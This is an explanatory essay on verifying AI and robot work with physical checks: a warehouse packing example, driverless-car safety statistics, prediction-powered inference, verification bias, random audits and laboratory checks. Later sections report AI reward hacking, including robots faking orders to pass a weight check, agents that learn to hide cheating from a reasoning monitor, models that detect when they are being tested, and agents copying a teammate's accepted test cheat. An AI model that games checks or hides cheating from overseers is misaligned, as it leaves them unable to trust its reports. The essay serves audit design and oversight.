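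An overseer could give the old checks partial credit. If each counts as half a new check, the warehouse needs 150 more clean checks after an update instead of 299. This is reasonable when the developer can show that the update changed little, but how much to count the old checks is a judgement that those checks can't confirm. A small change to how the robot recognises labels could leave most orders unaffected and ruin every order with a glass bottle.

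Conditions can also drift while the software stays the same. Robots that passed in July may do worse in December, when the warehouse sells more gift sets in odd-shaped boxes. To guard against this, the warehouse can count only recent checks. By opening 10 random orders a day, it always has 300 from the past 30 days, for $20 a day. If the error rate jumped to 2 percent overnight, it would still take five days on average to find the first mistake.

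### What driverless cars have shown so far

Fatal crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes an enormous amount of driving. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how much in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure rule, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

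Since real cars would have some fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to show that driverless cars caused 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers. It came to 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars were safe by test-driving them before release.

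In the December 2025 mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who reworked the problem argues that the calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Nobody would put a driverless car on the road without other evidence that it was safe, and the miles add to that evidence. But the researcher agrees that strong claims are still hard to prove, because how confident we can be after a period of safe driving depends heavily on how confident we could justifiably be before it.

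Google's project became Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost the 275 million in the RAND calculation. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars had caused none, the mileage would be just too low to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher than the human rate. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant comparison, and it doesn't report deaths separately.

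The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95 percent fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

Differences this large take far fewer miles to detect than the 20 percent difference Kalra and Paddock used as an example. If driverless cars reduced deaths by 80 percent, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that they were safer than the 2013 average. That is roughly twice what Waymo has driven, and its cars now cover millions of miles a week. But most of this evidence comes from cars already in public service, so Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about proving safety before release still holds. Waymo bases its release decisions on a safety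 case, which is a structured argument supported by tests and simulations, and uses the crash record to confirm those decisions afterwards.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own analysis of about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and Waymo supplied the mileage data, but the result supports the company's general claim.

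The results varied by city. IIHS found 35 percent fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures show 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84 percent fewer in Austin. The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and kinds of crash. Still, a single overall percentage can hide a lot of variation.

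The comparison also has limits that more miles in the same places won't remove. Waymo's figures leave out motorways, and none of its cities gets much snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person. Waymo also combines the miles from all its software versions, because dividing them would leave too few for each version. The total therefore covers several years of service, and a new version could be worse for some time before it changed noticeably.

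Serious failures are easier to notice in driving than in packing and most other physical tasks. People usually notice a serious crash, but a wrong shirt in a sealed box can go unnoticed for weeks. US rules also require companies to report serious crashes, so nearly every mile gets a check for serious failures at little extra cost. But outsiders also need mileage to calculate a crash rate, and IIHS notes that other driverless-car companies report their crashes without publishing their mileage.

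## Combining many cheap readings with a few physical checks

The sample sizes above count only the physical checks. The warehouse's camera covers all 10,000 orders a day, and its readings could reduce the number of boxes that workers have to open. Workers would still have to open some, because the camera passes 98 percent of orders when only 95 percent are right, and another million readings would show the same 98 percent.

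Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a way to use both kinds of evidence. Its simplest form, which survey statisticians call the difference estimator, has three steps:

1. Take the proxy's average over all cases. The camera passes 9,800 of 10,000 orders, or 98 percent.
2. Pick some cases at random, check them physically and find the average gap between the proxy and the truth. Suppose the warehouse opens 400 orders. The camera passed 392 of them, and 380 are right. There are 14 false passes and 2 false fails, so the gap is (14 − 2) ÷ 400, or 3 percent.
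3. Subtract the gap. The corrected estimate is 98 − 3 = 95 percent.

Let f be the proxy's reading and Y the result of the physical check, each 1 for a right order and 0 for a wrong one. With N cases in all and n physical checks, the estimate and its variance are:

- estimate = average of f over all N cases − average of (f − Y) over the n checked cases
- variance ≈ (variance of f − Y) ÷ n + (variance of f) ÷ N

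The 400 opened orders give 95 percent even without the camera, because they happen to contain the same share of flagged orders as the whole day. The correction matters when the sample is less typical. Suppose it contains 12 flagged orders instead of 8, with 9 of the 12 wrong, and the same 14 false passes. The estimate from the opened orders alone would be 94.25 percent right. The gap is now (14 − 3) ÷ 400, or 2.75 percent, so the corrected estimate is 95.25 percent, which is closer to the truth.

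In the original sample, f − Y has a variance of 0.0391, and f has a variance of 0.0196. The variance of the estimate is therefore 0.0391 ÷ 400 + 0.0196 ÷ 10,000, and its square root, the standard error, is about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.09 points without the camera. With the camera, the warehouse could get a standard error of 1.09 points by opening 335 orders instead of 400, saving about a sixth of the checks, or $130.

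The method works only if the checked cases represent the rest, and choosing them at random is the simplest way to ensure that. Suppose the workers open 400 small boxes because those are quick to repack. The camera rarely misses a mistake when no item covers another, so the measured gap would be close to zero and the "corrected" estimate would stay near 98 percent. The formula would still give a small standard error, because it measures only the error from random sampling and not the bias from choosing small boxes.

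The camera's maker must also not have used the 400 orders to tune its software, or the camera would do unusually well on them. A gap measured before the robots train on the camera's score is weak evidence of the gap afterwards, because the robots can learn during training to produce false passes.

### What determines the saving

This camera saves few physical checks because it passes nearly every order. It misjudges roughly 4 percent of orders, and a broken camera that passed every order would misjudge roughly 5 percent. When results are yes or no and failures are rare, the variance of f − Y is close to the share of cases the proxy gets wrong, and the variance of Y is close to the share of tasks that fail. The proxy therefore saves many checks only if it is wrong much less often than the robots fail.

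A camera that caught 90 percent of the wrong orders, with the same 50 false fails a day, would meet that condition. The warehouse could then open 88 orders and learn as much as it would from opening 400 without a camera.

A consistent error does no harm. If a scale always reads 5 grams too heavy, a few checks reveal the error and the correction removes it. The variance comes from errors that differ from case to case.

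A bad enough proxy makes the estimate worse. If a camera flagged a tenth of all orders for no reason, the warehouse would have to open about 1,250 orders to match what 400 would tell it without the camera. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the proxy a weight, λ:

estimate = average of Y over the checked cases + λ × (average of f over all cases − average of f over the checked cases)

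A weight of 0 leaves out the proxy, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The checked cases show which weight gives the smallest variance. For the warehouse it is about 0.7, which raises the saving from a sixth to a fifth. With a yes-or-no proxy, using that weight amounts to estimating the share of correct orders separately among those the camera passed (378 of 392) and those it flagged (2 of 8), then combining the two estimates in proportion to group size.

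### When only suspicious cases get a check

Because of verification bias, a firm that opens only the flagged orders reports an error rate of 1.5 percent instead of 5. It will probably also believe that its camera catches every mistake, since it has never found one the camera missed. It does learn correctly that 75 percent of flagged orders are wrong. But its records are compatible with any overall error rate from 1.5 percent, if all the unopened orders are right, to 99.5 percent, if all of them are wrong.

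Opening some passed orders helps, but the firm can still misread the results. Suppose it opens all the flagged orders and a random 392 of the others:

| Camera's verdict | Orders | Opened | Wrong among those opened | Estimated wrong in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Passed | 9,800 | 392 | 14 | 350 |

Each opened order in the second row stands for 25 orders, so the 14 mistakes found there stand for 350. The camera therefore catches 150 of 500 mistakes, or 30 percent. If the firm counted only opened orders, it would overestimate this rate as 91 percent (150 of 164).

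This scaling-up is the classic correction for verification bias, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983 for medical tests. Doctors face the same problem because they seldom order a risky or expensive examination for a patient whose first test looked normal. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) applies the correction to a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had an ultrasound stress test of the heart. Doctors then examined the arteries directly in 62.5 percent of the patients who tested positive and 6.9 percent of those who tested negative. Among the patients they examined, the stress test had caught 43 of 58 cases of heart disease, or 74 percent, but the correction lowers that figure to 24 percent.

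That figure may be wrong too. Of the 28 patients who tested negative but were examined anyway, 15 had the disease. The correction assumes that the other 379 were just as likely to have it, which is doubtful if doctors picked those 28 because of worrying symptoms. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, point out that nobody can test this assumption with the data at hand, because it concerns reasons that nobody recorded. Without the assumption, the share of cases caught could be anything from 10 to 83 percent. A warehouse has the same problem if its workers open the passed orders that "look odd" to them.

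The correction is also unstable when the checks find only a few missed cases. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) describe an invented screening programme with 500 patients, in which 40 of the 400 with normal scans have a biopsy anyway. The corrected share of cancers caught by the scan is 77 percent if two of those biopsies find cancer, 87 percent if one does, and 100 percent if none does. They also found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100 percent after correction, which one missed case would have lowered to 70 percent.

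If the warehouse opened 100 passed orders, it could easily find anywhere from two to five wrong ones. Finding two would suggest that the camera catches 43 percent of wrong orders, and finding five would suggest 23 percent.

A further error arises when the two groups get different checks. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a quick test for elbow fractures, in which patients who tested positive were meant to have an X-ray and those who tested negative were meant to get a phone call a week or so later. But 181 of those who tested negative also had an X-ray. Judged by X-rays alone, a negative result was less reliable than the study had reported, and fell short of the 97 percent that doctors wanted for ruling out a fracture. A warehouse makes the same error if it opens flagged orders but waits for complaints about the rest. If customers report half of the 350 wrong orders, the warehouse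 will calculate an error rate of 3.25 percent.

### Simulated trials as the cheap reading

Robot developers can use a simulator as a proxy for physical trials and run it thousands of times. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to simulator results in SureSim, a method they describe in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. A real robot arm and a simulated one then attempted the same task with the same object from nearly the same starting position. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp.

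Real attempts are sensitive to tiny differences in position, so one simulated attempt poorly predicts one real attempt. The researchers therefore ran 20 simulated attempts from points within a 2 cm square around each real starting position and averaged the scores. This made the proxy less noisy without extra work on the real robot.

They tested two policies: one that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had trained further on seven objects. Each estimate used 60 real results and their simulated counterparts, plus hundreds or thousands of simulated results for other objects.

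| Policy and starting positions | Average real score | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the gap | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, five positions | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

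According to the variance formula, the tomato policy should have saved more than a third of the trials. It probably saved fewer than predicted because Badithela and colleagues used stricter confidence intervals, which are valid for any number of trials. The usual formula relies on an approximation that can fail in small samples.

In the last row, adding simulations didn't help, even though the simulator's average of 0.93 was close to the real 0.98. The robot nearly always succeeded from those three positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the few exceptions. The gap between simulated and real scores varied twice as much as the real scores did. A developer who compared only averages might have trusted the simulator. Since robots that are ready for use should also succeed nearly always, simulators may save the fewest trials just when developers need precise estimates of rare failures.

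The researchers' choice of objects is also a weakness. The 60 real results came from a random sample of the 120 objects, but the researchers took the extra simulated objects from existing collections of 3D models, filtered to resemble the real ones. In simulation, π0 averaged 0.82 with models of the real objects and 0.77 with the extra ones. The method therefore lowers the estimate of real performance by about 5 points, which is correct only if the extra objects better represent what the robot will handle.

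In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger benefit from only 20 paired trials. They repeated the exercise with three sets of 20, and for one policy the real trials alone gave success rates from 55 to 75 percent. Correcting the three estimates with simulations reduced their standard deviation from 11.5 percentage points to 2.6. The set that had given 55 percent now gave 66, close to the 65 percent from a larger number of real trials.

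This may be partly luck. The simulator and the real robot agreed in only 41 of that policy's 60 paired trials. At that level of agreement, the formula predicts that plain correction would raise the standard error of a 20-trial estimate from about 10 points to about 12. Three sets are too few to show that this prediction is wrong.

### Choosing the most informative trials

All these methods pick the physical checks at random. A developer might do better by choosing trials whose results are hard to predict. Liao, Cui and colleagues tested this in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (July 2026), using a real robot arm and three tasks, such as setting a cup upright. They varied the object's position on the table, the table's height and the position of a camera. They first ran every reachable combination, 2,331 trials of about a minute each, so they would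 know the right answer.

They then simulated an evaluator who could run only 100 trials per task. The evaluator starts with 30 random trials and fits a statistical model that predicts the robot's score for every untested combination and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The evaluator then runs the trial expected to reduce the uncertainty most, refits the model with the result, and repeats this until all 100 trials are used.

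Random testing did well, but most versions of the active method matched or beat it. They typically reached random testing's best accuracy with 20 to 40 fewer trials. The time saved in practice could be smaller, because the evaluator only looked up results that the researchers had already collected. In a live test, the method might require a new table height or camera position before almost every trial, while someone working through a list could do all the trials at one height together.

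The goal was to map where the robot succeeds and fails. The average of the chosen trials would be a poor estimate of the overall success rate, because the method is designed to pick unusual cases. The model's predictions can fill in the untested combinations, but the estimate's accuracy then depends on the model's. A cautious evaluator could also report the average of the 30 random trials, which is unbiased but imprecise.

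### Correcting unequal selection by weighting

An evaluator can favour informative cases and still get an unbiased average by leaving the final choice to chance. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each case its own probability π of a physical check and divide each gap found by that probability:

estimate = average over all cases of [f + (Y − f) ÷ π if checked, or f if not]

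An order with a 1 in 40 chance of being opened represents 40 similar orders, so any gap found in it is counted 40 times. The best probability of checking each kind of case is proportional to the typical size of the proxy's error on it. In experiments with survey, census and protein data, the method in some cases saved 80 percent or more of the checks that classical methods would need.

Suppose the warehouse notices that in 980 of the passed orders one item covers another, and that these contain 280 of the camera's 350 false passes. It could divide its 400 or so checks like this:

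| Group | Orders | Chance of opening | Orders opened on average | Camera errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 1 in 5 | 40 | 50 |
| Passed, with a covered item | 980 | 1 in 7 | 140 | 280 |
| Passed, nothing covered | 8,820 | 1 in 40 | about 220 | 70 |

The standard error falls from 1.0 point to about 0.7. Without the camera, the warehouse would have to open more than 900 randomly chosen orders to reach the same precision.

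If covered items turn out not to matter and false passes are spread evenly over all passed orders, the third group contains 315 false passes instead of 70. The estimate is still right on average, but each false pass found in that group adds 40 to the estimated count. The standard error rises to about 1.15 points, which is worse than a plain random sample would have given.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show this happening with a survey on approval of a presidential candidate. They trained a model on too little data, so its uncertainty scores were unreliable, and questioning the people with the highest scores gave less precise results than questioning people at random. They fix this by mixing the unequal sampling probabilities with equal ones, moving closer to equal the less reliable the scores seem. In the survey, the mixture gave more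 precise results than either strategy alone. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address the same weakness by learning a smooth rule that turns noisy uncertainty scores into sampling probabilities.

Weighting has two requirements, and a busy warehouse could easily break either. Staff must set and record each order's probability of being opened before the draw, so they can't open a box on a hunch and count it afterwards. Every order must also have some chance of being opened. A firm that opens only flagged orders gives the other 9,800 a probability of zero, so it has no gaps from those orders to weight.

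## Audits of a system that can adapt to them

The sampling formulas so far assume that checking one packed order doesn't affect the others. This assumption can fail when an AI system learns from its results, because its behaviour can come to depend on which orders are checked.

Suppose the warehouse's workers always take their sample from the conveyor nearest the break room. If a wrong box found there lowers the robots' reward, training will favour careful packing on that conveyor and fast packing on all the others. After a month the workers might open 299 boxes without finding a mistake, but this would be evidence about that conveyor only.

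A *random audit*, a physical check on cases picked by chance, solves this problem because the system cannot predict which cases will be checked. But the warehouse can use the sample sizes in the earlier sections only to measure an error rate. The number of audits needed to stop the robots from cheating depends on how much they gain by it.

### Paying to find out the truth

Economists have studied the human version of this problem since the 1970s. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, considered people who know how much they have, which others must pay to find out. The theory offers one explanation for simple loans, in which the lender accepts a fixed repayment and pays to inspect the borrower's books only if the borrower claims to be unable to repay.

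Checking every such claim is expensive. Mookherjee and Png's *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) showed that, under very general conditions, a tax authority does better to audit some reports at random and reward the taxpayers whose reports turn out to be true. If the penalty for lying is large enough, a small chance of an audit makes lying unprofitable, and the authority saves the money it would have spent on other audits. Brzustowski and Erlanson's *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (2024) considers an overseer who can audit only some of the people who ask for a share of a resource. The best scheme in that case also includes random audits, targeted by what people claim.

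As von Stengel (2014) explains in *Recursive Inspection Games*, an inspection game sets an inspector with limited resources against somebody who gains by breaking the rules, and researchers have applied such games to arms control, tax, fare evasion and pollution. If the inspector always came, nobody would cheat and the visits would be wasted, but without any visits everybody would cheat. In the simplest game, set out in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), both sides therefore choose partly by chance, and some cheating persists.

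The best random schedule is sometimes uneven. Suppose an inspector can visit a building site once in a five-day week, and the contractor sees the visit. The contractor gains 1 by cheating successfully and loses 1 if caught. If every day is equally likely, the contractor can wait for the visit and cheat the next day, which works 80 percent of the time. Under von Stengel's formula, the chance of a visit is 1 in 6 on each day from Monday to Thursday and 1 in 3 on Friday, so waiting works only two-thirds of the time.

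Von Stengel also shows that an inspector who can commit to a random schedule does better, because the other side then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. After the final inspection, nothing discourages cheating, so an audit budget shouldn't visibly run out. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes inspection plans in which the chance of a visit doesn't depend on how many have already happened. The warehouse can do this with a separate random draw for every order. A robot whose box was just opened is then as likely as any other to have its next one opened.

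A field experiment in Chile supports the case for unpredictable visits. Chile bans the sale of hake, an endangered fish, every September. In *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018) varied the predictability and frequency of street market inspections, and sent mystery shoppers to see what vendors really sold. Vendors hid the hake, or put it on ice and claimed to have bought it before the ban. Predictable visits were ineffective, while unpredictable ones greatly reduced sales. More frequent visits backfired, apparently because they helped vendors learn the inspectors' routine sooner.

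### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose an honest attempt earns 1 with probability s and otherwise earns nothing. A faked attempt earns 1 unless an audit catches it, in which case it earns −F. A packing robot could fake an order by adding any item that brings the box to the expected weight, instead of searching for the right one. If q is the share of attempts that get an audit, the average rewards are:

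- honest attempt = s
- faked attempt = (1 − q) − qF

Faking doesn't pay when the honest average is at least as high, which means that

F ≥ (1 − q − s) ÷ q

The table shows the smallest penalty that meets this condition, as a multiple of the reward for a success.

| Audit rate | Honest attempts succeed 20% of the time | 60% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79 | 39 | 9 |
| 2% | 39 | 19 | 4 |
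| 5% | 15 | 7 | 1 |
| 10% | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 40% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a system's honest attempts succeed 60 percent of the time, auditing 2 percent of attempts deters faking only if the penalty for a caught fake is at least 19 times the reward for a success. If a caught fake merely earns nothing, the overseer has to audit 40 percent of attempts. With 10,000 orders a day and a price of $2 per audit, auditing costs $400 a day at the 2 percent rate and $8,000 a day at the 40 percent rate.

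The incentive to fake is greatest on tasks where honest work seldom succeeds. A developer who audits every task at the same rate may therefore deter faking on easy tasks but encourage it on hard ones. The condition also assumes that audits detect every fake they examine. If they detect only half, q is effectively half the audit rate.

With a small budget and no penalty, spreading the audits evenly can be the worst choice. An audit rate of 2 percent would deter nothing in the 60 percent case, but the same number of audits could cover 40 percent of the orders in a group that makes up 5 percent of the total, such as boxes of medicine. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) makes this argument about traffic police. When there are few police, it is better to tell drivers where they are, so that at least nobody speeds on those roads, but secrecy makes drivers obey the law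 everywhere when police are plentiful or fines are high. A warehouse that concentrated its audits this way would still need a few random ones among the other orders.

### What training does with a rare penalty

A person can decide never to risk a fine after just hearing about it, but reinforcement learning adjusts a system only in response to rewards and penalties that the system has actually received.

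The drawer study used training rounds of 126 attempts. If 12 of those attempts were fakes and 2 percent of attempts were audited, the probability that no fake is audited would be 0.98¹², or about 78 percent. In most rounds, the fakes would earn a perfect score while honest attempts averaged 0.6, so training would make faking more common. An occasional penalty of 19 should balance these gains over many rounds, but only if the training procedure applies it at full strength.

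Some training procedures don't preserve the size of a penalty. Developers may cap extreme rewards, or they may subtract the group's average from each reward and divide by the spread within the group. Suppose they use the second method, and in a group of eight attempts, seven earn 1 and an audit catches the other. With a penalty of 19, the caught attempt gets an adjusted score of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. A penalty of 1 gives exactly the same adjusted scores, so the larger penalty has no added effect. Any undetected fakes among the seven also get a positive score. If all eight attempts are fakes, the scores add up to zero, and training does little to discourage faking.

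Auditing more often can therefore be more effective than raising the penalty. The chance that 12 fakes all go undetected is 28 percent at an audit rate of 10 percent, but only 0.2 percent at a rate of 40 percent. A developer who can't afford the higher rate for every attempt could use it for the tasks where honest work fails most often.

Penalties can also teach a system to hide its cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites work by Baker and colleagues, who trained AI agents with a reward that depended partly on a monitor of their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it. A system has much less opportunity to hide cheating from an inspector who opens a box, because a wrong shirt is hard to disguise. The risk is greater when the physical check can miss a fake, as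 a pressure test can with a badly repaired pipe.

### The threat of an audit on Indonesian village roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2006) tested how people respond to the threat of an audit, using 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4 percent of such projects. In randomly chosen areas, officials learned before construction began that auditors would definitely come and would present their findings at a public village meeting.

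Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. After construction, engineers dug ten holes, 40 cm square, at random places in each road and measured the sand, rock and gravel to estimate how much the village had used. Surveyors also collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Since some material is lost even when nobody steals, Olken built four 60-metre test roads with known quantities of material and had engineers measure those too. The villagers didn't know about the engineering survey until the engineers arrived.

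In villages that expected an audit, 19.2 percent of the reported spending was missing, compared with 27.7 percent in the other villages. The effect was similar whether or not the auditors had already visited during construction, so the threat of an audit probably caused it. An audit cost about $335 and reduced the missing money by about $468.

Even when villages were certain to be audited, a fifth of the money still went missing, because an audit doesn't always lead to a penalty. In the deterrence condition, q therefore has to be the chance of a penalty. The auditors found problems in 90 percent of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and were rarely enough for a prosecution. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose.

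Some of the misconduct may also have shifted to hiring, which the auditors didn't check. Relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road. Olken considers this suggestive evidence of a switch to nepotism, though relatives may have been more reliable workers. Similarly, if audits checked only the contents of a box, a packing robot might learn to pack the right vase but stop protecting it from breaking.

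### Who picks and pays the auditor

An audit can also fail because the auditor has a reason not to find problems. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to submit yearly audits, but they chose and paid the auditors. An audit often cost less than the measurements it required, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator and 473 plants. For about half the plants, chosen at random, they changed the system in four ways:

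1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work.
3. Independent engineers repeated 20 percent of the readings, chosen at random. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeated ones earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent of plants exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which made plants look legal but not suspiciously clean.

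The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. The plants also cut emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from better firms. Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

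A robot supplier that chooses which warehouse to test, or pays the inspector only after a good result, creates the same conflict of interest. The buyer can avoid it by choosing the inspector, fixing the fee in advance and having someone else repeat some of the checks. If the warehouse opens 100 random orders a day, a second worker could re-inspect 20 of them for about $40. An AI manager that hires people for physical tasks, as some of Andon Labs' agents do, shouldn't choose or pay the people who audit its own work.

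### Tests that the system can recognise

Even an honest, independent auditor can get a worthless result if the system can tell that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, detected official emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The official notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the clues the software used, including steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. These matched the official test procedure precisely.

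Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the software. A regulator could have tested 2,995 of these cars without a failure, but the result would have applied only to cars in a laboratory. *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* (DieselNet) reports that the authorities uncovered the software after an independent analysis. *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (NACS, 2015) reports that the EPA then told manufacturers it would stop relying on laboratory tests alone and add tests designed to find such devices.

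Volkswagen installed its software on purpose, but training could produce a similar difference in behaviour without anyone intending it. If a system is penalised only in tests, training favours using any clue that distinguishes a test from ordinary work. By 2026, some leading AI models were showing signs of detecting when they were being evaluated. Such signs don't prove that a model behaves worse outside tests, but they make good test results weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

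A robot may have many clues that it is in a physical test. The shelves may be unusually tidy, the customers' names may be invented, or an engineer may be standing next to it. The warehouse can find out whether this matters by comparing official tests with ordinary orders that workers open after the robot has sealed them. If workers found 3 mistakes in 300 test boxes and 15 in 300 ordinary boxes, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. The warehouse would still need to check whether the test orders were easier before concluding that the robot recognised the test.

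### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

Training changes the AI model itself, but a system can also adapt to a check while the model stays the same. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to trick the test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. In the main experiments, 4 percent of agents cheated when a shared record showed only honest work by their teammates. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too.

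The set-up made cheating unusually tempting because honest work could never pass. In the deterrence condition, s is therefore zero, so without a penalty the overseer would have to audit every attempt. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalised, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent, though most agents still cheated. This is closer to Olken's experiment than to training, because the agents changed their behaviour after reading about a penalty they had not received themselves.

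Catching the cheat didn't stop it from spreading either. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. One explanation is that agents can learn how to pass the test even from a rejected cheat. Vaid suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help limit the spread.

Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20 percent cheated if the record didn't show whether the earlier cheat had passed, compared with 82 percent if it showed that the cheat had been accepted. The tasks were all programming problems, so the figures may not apply to physical work. Robots that can't see one another's results couldn't copy a cheat this way, but AI agents that plan warehouse work from a shared log could, and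 one false pass in that log might affect many orders.

### Designing the audit

The simplest way to keep an audit unpredictable is to choose the case after the work is finished. If a computer picks a box to inspect only after the robot has sealed it, the robot can't detect while packing which box will be checked. Staff are less reliable at making this choice, because people who try to choose at random tend to follow habits. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) recommends automating such decisions for the same reason. Where an audit needs preparation, such as closing a road to dig up a pipe, the crew can keep the location from the AI system until the work being audited is done.

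An audit also needs to happen before the result being audited can do harm. The warehouse can mark an order as "awaiting audit" instead of "accepted" until the computer has made the draw, and withhold the robot's reward until any inspection is complete. The wait is a matter of minutes for a box, but a repair may fail years later, which is too long to wait. In that case, the developer should at least keep provisional successes separate from confirmed ones in the training data.

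The switching rules for sampling batches allow fewer inspections after a good record, which is reasonable when the product cannot react to inspection. A system that can adapt may behave well only while inspections are frequent, so its good record may not predict what it does once they are relaxed. The overseer should therefore keep a minimum audit rate however good the record is.

The AI must not be able to change the list of cases to audit or the measuring instrument, including the expected weights the scale relies on. The inspector should use a separate copy of the order and test the scale with known weights, much as Olken tested the engineers' methods on roads with known contents. The results should also go into a record that the AI can't edit.

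Finally, it helps to keep some audits out of training. Olken's engineers didn't share their findings with the government auditors, and the mystery shoppers in Chile didn't fine anyone, so both measured behaviour without becoming another inspection for people to adapt to. The warehouse could use 80 of its 100 daily audits for rewards and penalties and keep 20 for measurement, which would give it 300 independent checks every 15 days. This would weaken deterrence, and with 10,000 orders a day and a success rate of 60 percent, the penalty needed to make faking unprofitable would rise from 39 to 49.

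## Laboratory work and the checking of AI-run experiments

Anyone who opens a warehouse box can see whether the right shirt is inside, but a chemist who finds a powder in a furnace needs an instrument to identify it and some skill to read the instrument. Laboratories therefore usually run a series of physical checks, each covering a way the previous one could mislead.

Suppose an AI system designs a protein to neutralise a scorpion toxin. Roughly from cheapest to dearest, the checks would be:

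1. Computed score: software predicts whether the protein will stick to the toxin.
2. First assay: a laboratory makes the protein and measures whether it sticks. An assay is a test that measures one property of a sample.
3. Control: the laboratory repeats the assay with an unrelated protein that shouldn't stick. If it does, the first result means little.
4. Second instrument: a different method, with different faults, measures the same property.
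5. Repeat elsewhere: another laboratory makes and tests the protein from the written instructions.
6. Function in use: someone finds out whether the protein protects cells, then animals and eventually people.

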